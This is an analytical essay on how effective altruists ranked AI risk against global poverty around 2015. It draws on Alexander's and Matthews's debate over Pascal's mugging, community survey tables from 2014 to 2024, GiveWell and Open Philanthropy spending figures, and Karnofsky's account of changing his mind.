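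In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander disputed Matthews's numbers. Matthews had written that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cut the risk by 10^-17 or by something like 10^-66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the gift saves 10^35 expected lives in the first case and practically none in the second. Alexander replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. To show how small it is, he imagined that a researcher wins the lottery twice in a row, an election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a perfect tie, and just afterwards the researcher is swept up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. Multiplying his rough odds for each event gave 10^-65, which is still ten times the probability that Matthews had treated as a real possibility.

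Alexander is right that people can't add zeros to a probability until the answer suits them. But ruling out 10^-66 still leaves an enormous range of possible probabilities, and nearly all of them make AI the better cause when multiplied by 10^52 lives. This is what Matthews and Srinivasan were complaining about. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a gift makes matters worse, and a probability of harm only slightly larger than the probability of benefit would reverse the answer. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk. He wrote that he could not justify this, and called it "a sanity-preserving exception".

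Both men said that the people working on AI risk did not rely on Pascal's mugging. Carey pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had come up with the problem as an unsolved puzzle about how to reason, and that the institute had rejected such arguments years before. But people at the conference still made them. Under Carey's post, another attendee reported an experience like Matthews's and wrote that "people definitely used this reasoning". Carey conceded that if the argument was annoying people even at Effective Altruism Global, those making it should probably stop. Srinivasan was attacking an argument that effective altruists did make in 2015, but the case for AI safety could be made without it.

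### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews returned to the subject in *The AI people have been right a lot*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. By then he was employed by one of the main funders of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He again recalled that AI risk had dominated the event and that most of his conversations with attendees had been about AI. This is the same witness's account eleven years later, so it adds little to the evidence. He did add that the organisers had allowed journalists to report everything on the record, and that they changed this rule for later conferences because of him.

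Matthews later changed his opinion of AI completely and thought it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. In 2015 he had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for the danger if it were real, and he had distrusted anything that required several leaps of imagination. Some of the people he met at the conference went on to shape the field. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, spoke on a panel about life as an effective altruist and later founded the safety group Redwood Research.

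By December 2026 the leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

People could have been right in 2015 that AI was important and still have reasoned badly about it. Some said that AI deserved attention because human-level machines might arrive within decades. That was a forecast, and events since then have supported it. Others said that AI deserved attention however small the chance of success. Their argument would have justified the same donations if AI had stalled in 2016, so the progress since then can't show that it was right. Matthews doesn't take back his objection to that argument, and he has no reason to.

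Progress in AI doesn't show that the safety work did any good, either. One commenter under Matthews's post granted that the movement had been right about the technology, but doubted that it had changed much. He argued that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box, and that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before. Other commenters credited the movement with helping to staff government safety institutes and independent evaluators, often with people willing to take lower-paid jobs. Another thought a stronger criticism was that early safety advocates had started the race between AI companies sooner, partly by helping to get OpenAI founded. That is close to the worry in Matthews's 2015 article that Srinivasan left out, and it has held up better than the rest of his case against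 AI.

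## What surveys and spending show about priorities in 2015

Matthews could report only on the people he met at one conference. In May 2014 and again in November 2015, two months after Srinivasan's essay appeared, volunteers surveyed the wider movement about which causes people supported. Neither survey is precise, but poverty led by so much that only enormous errors could change the order.

### What members supported

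In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 self-described effective altruists. Respondents could support as many causes as they liked.

| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity (promoting or supporting effective giving) | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritisation (research comparing causes) | 345 | 42% |
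| AI risks | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other far-future concerns | 233 | 29% |

AI had 332 supporters, and all other existential risks together had 301. This fits Srinivasan's claim that AI was the existential risk effective altruists worried about most, although the margin is small and respondents did not have to say how strongly they felt. Climate change is hard to compare because people who feared catastrophic warming and people who just cared about forests may both have chosen environmentalism.

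*What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (Gaensbauer, 2015) pointed out that the categories overlap, since AI is itself an existential risk and almost anyone could say they cared about the far future. AI, other existential risks and the far future received 866 expressions of support from 441 people. Three quarters of those people supported work on AI, so by 2014 most people in the movement who worried about humanity's long-run survival also worried about AI.

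Unlike the 2014 answers, the 2015 answers show which cause people put first. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy 2016) presents the results for .impact, the volunteer group behind the survey. Of 2,352 self-described effective altruists, 37 per cent named poverty as the top priority. Cause prioritisation came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI and other far-future work, which were separate options, each had at most that share. Together, they had at most about half as much support as poverty.

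McCormick (2017) reports in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* that about 16 per cent of respondents to the earlier surveys thought AI should get no resources. So in late 2015, effective altruists who wanted to spend nothing on AI probably outnumbered those who considered it the top priority.

### Less Wrong and the problem of sampling

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the volunteers couldn't draw a random sample. They used a convenience sample of people they could reach through Facebook groups, mailing lists, websites and friends. One of those websites was Less Wrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded and whose users had discussed the dangers of AI for years. In 2014, 31 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism there, compared with 20 per cent in 2015.

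The 2014 team advertised the survey on Less Wrong but failed to get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to distribute it, so they probably reached too many people interested in AI and too few of the donors who followed GiveWell's advice on malaria nets. Poverty still came first in the survey, even though such a sample would make AI look more popular than it was.

Existential risk had the support of 46 per cent of respondents who came through the Less Wrong link, 40 per cent of those from the main Facebook group and 34 per cent of those whom Hurford and colleagues contacted personally. In their appendix, Hurford and colleagues mark this difference as highly significant in a table, but write underneath that it isn't significant. A rough test on these three groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain the gap.

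The dispute doesn't affect the ranking. Support for poverty was 66, 76 and 71 per cent in the same three groups, so reweighting the groups could not put existential risk ahead. The team also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group. Only 28 replied, too few for firm conclusions, but 75 per cent of them supported poverty and 39 per cent existential risk, almost exactly the same as among the Facebook members who had volunteered.

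None of this helps with people every channel missed, such as members of student groups who never read the forums. In 2015 .impact first released the survey only to the Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share it, and then compared those answers with later ones. It found no statistically significant difference in people's main cause.

### Where the money went

Poverty had an even larger lead in spending. Between February 2015 and January 2016, GiveWell tracked $110.1 million in "money moved", its term for donations it is confident its recommendations caused. All of it went to charities working on health or poverty in developing countries. GiveDirectly, the charity Srinivasan had started supporting, received $54.1 million, and the Against Malaria Foundation received $38.3 million.

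Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, provided $70.4 million of the total. It also made 20 grants worth $6.4 million on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project. The $1,186,000 grant for AI safety was the largest of the 20 and made up 19 per cent of their value, ahead of $1 million for a campaign on Federal Reserve policy and $900,000 for a campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York. It also exceeded the combined grants for a panel on biological attacks ($300,000) and work on governing solar geoengineering ($500,000). AI therefore ranked first among global catastrophes in the Open Philanthropy Project's spending, as it had in the 2014 survey.

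AI's share of the total depends mostly on how much of Musk's money one counts. The table adds GiveWell's money moved, the 20 grants and Musk's contribution under each definition.

| What counts as AI safety money | Amount | Share of combined total |
|---|---|---|
| The Open Philanthropy Project's grant alone | $1.2 million | 1.0% |
| All the awards the Future of Life Institute announced in July | About $7 million | 5.7% |
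| The Open Philanthropy Project's grant and Musk's entire pledge | $11.2 million | 8.8% |

The last row overstates AI's share, because Musk's pledge covered three years and the poverty donations cover one. But none of the rows includes what smaller donors gave directly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or the ordinary budgets of the academic centres in Oxford and Cambridge. These would have had to total about $99 million for AI funding to match poverty donations. All 300 applicants to the Future of Life Institute together requested roughly that amount, and most of them received no money from the institute.

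Srinivasan wrote in September 2015, before the year's total was known. The latest full-year figure was $28.2 million, for 2014, and Musk's pledge alone was more than a third of that. Observers therefore had more reason to think that AI was catching up than they did once the 2015 total was available.

GiveWell's donors were also not all effective altruists. More than 14,000 people gave to its recommended charities that year, about five times as many as answered the survey, and many may never have used the term. But their giving helps test Srinivasan's suggestion about Silicon Valley. GiveWell reported that about 60 per cent of its larger donors worked in technology or finance. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and his foundation gave GiveWell's charities $59 for every dollar it gave to AI safety. If people in technology wanted to believe that computing was the most important cause, most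 of those who gave through GiveWell did not donate accordingly.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Grants tend to follow changes of opinion by a year or more, so the spending figures understate how far the movement's leaders had moved by 2015. The best-documented case is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he describes how he went from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He gives the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

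Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, from people who would later become associated with effective altruism. He found it fascinating and could see the logic. But hardly any experts endorsed it, so he assumed that computer scientists had strong objections they weren't bothering to explain. By 2012 he thought the missing objection might be that future AI could be a "tool" that gives people information to act on, rather than an "agent" that pursues goals by itself. That year he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

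Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not seem to have specific reasons for dismissing them. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, thought it made much the same case as the institute he had criticised, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms convincing, and nobody used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that AI researchers had no unspoken objections.

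This inference is sensible but limited. It removed a reason to assume that Bostrom was wrong, but the lack of a good rebuttal from people who had barely considered the question is not strong evidence that he was right. Karnofsky also cites what he had learned about machine learning, which made agents seem easier to build, and their workings harder to inspect, than he had thought.

Karnofsky's account fits badly with Srinivasan's suspicion of flattery. He had worked in finance, not computing, and he published his doubts years before he had any grants to defend. But he confirms her description of the reasoning. Most of the institute's supporters he met in the early years relied on the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". He rejected this argument and later funded the cause for other reasons.

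In September 2015 Karnofsky was still undecided about AI risk, though the Open Philanthropy Project had named AI a priority that March. He wondered whether Musk's money and the publicity around Bostrom's *Superintelligence* meant that the field no longer needed help. During 2015 he also came to expect very powerful AI sooner than he had before. In May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) that AI risk would be "a major priority in 2016".

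### Poverty in public, AI in private?

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on Gleiberman's research but is harsher than she is, accusing leaders of deliberately using poverty to attract donations and recruits for an AI agenda.

Karnofsky's account supports Gleiberman's view that the interest in AI was there from the beginning. In 2007, before effective altruism had a name, people in the circles it emerged from were already urging others to take AI risk seriously. But Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder and one of the movement's most influential leaders, remained unconvinced for the next five years and said so publicly. GiveWell's staff could hardly have been using malaria nets as bait for a cause he was arguing against.

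Later survey data show only partly what happened to recruits. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, matched the responses of 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 started rating AI as a top or near-top priority and 7 stopped, a net gain of 29. For poverty, 9 people started and 17 stopped.

So people who stayed in the movement did tend to move towards AI. A bait-and-switch would produce this pattern, but so would good arguments or a wish to agree with one's friends. The 184 were all still around after two years, so they don't include anyone whom the talk of AI had driven away. In the 2015 survey, newcomers were less keen on fighting poverty than veterans were, which doesn't fit well with Techdirt's version, because one would expect the opposite if poverty was the bait. By 2017, newcomers were the keener group.

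### How effective altruists judged the essay

Members who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum complained more about Srinivasan's phrase "AI research" and her account of motives than about her ranking of causes. One commenter objected that people worried about extinction wanted to fund safety research in particular and were, if anything, wary of funding AI in general. The Future of Life Institute's grant rules support this claim.

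The same commenter noted that Musk, Thiel and Tallinn were not AI researchers, so fear of AI did not make their own work look more important. One would expect people with their careers to be optimistic about new technology, so the commenter thought their alarm should count for something. Another commenter added that concern about safety might well go against the technology industry's interests. This is a reasonable reply about the three donors, but a weaker one about people who hoped to be paid to do safety research.

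The member who started the thread was also open about the movement's interest in AI. The post listed the wish to shape the future through AI among the things that made effective altruism radical, along with giving away most of one's money and caring about all sentient beings.

### After 2015

Support for AI work grew steadily but took years to catch up with support for poverty work. In the 2017 survey, 601 people, or 41 per cent, rated poverty the top priority, and 237, or 16 per cent, chose AI. The share who wanted no resources for AI had fallen to about 6 per cent. McCormick also found some support for Srinivasan's remark about Silicon Valley. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 63 per cent of respondents considered AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45 per cent elsewhere. But fewer than one in ten of the people who put AI first lived in the Bay Area.

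Poverty still ranked first two years later, with climate change second and AI third, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. AI took the lead only in the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that 35 per cent rated AI risks as a top priority and 30 per cent global health and poverty. Respondents could give several causes the top rating, so many people may be in both groups. The two causes tied on average rating. Biosecurity, the next most popular catastrophic risk, was a top priority for 15 per cent.

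The people most involved in the movement give more priority to the future. Highly engaged respondents would give 39 per cent of effective altruism's resources to longtermist causes, including global catastrophes, and 30 per cent to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 30 per cent to longtermist causes and 46 per cent to near-term help. Pedersen and Moss also found that people who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects tended to rate AI higher and global poverty lower. Srinivasan criticised this attitude, and it is still associated with concern about AI, even though many members now expect dangerous AI within a decade and don't need to appeal to tiny probabilities to justify working on it.

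Srinivasan asked why anyone would buy malaria nets when there was a robot apocalypse to stop. Her question therefore fits the movement of 2024 better than that of 2015, when most effective altruists would have told her to buy the nets, and they and their donors were buying them in very large numbers. She did not predict that these priorities would change, but AI risk, the cause she singled out, was about to grow.
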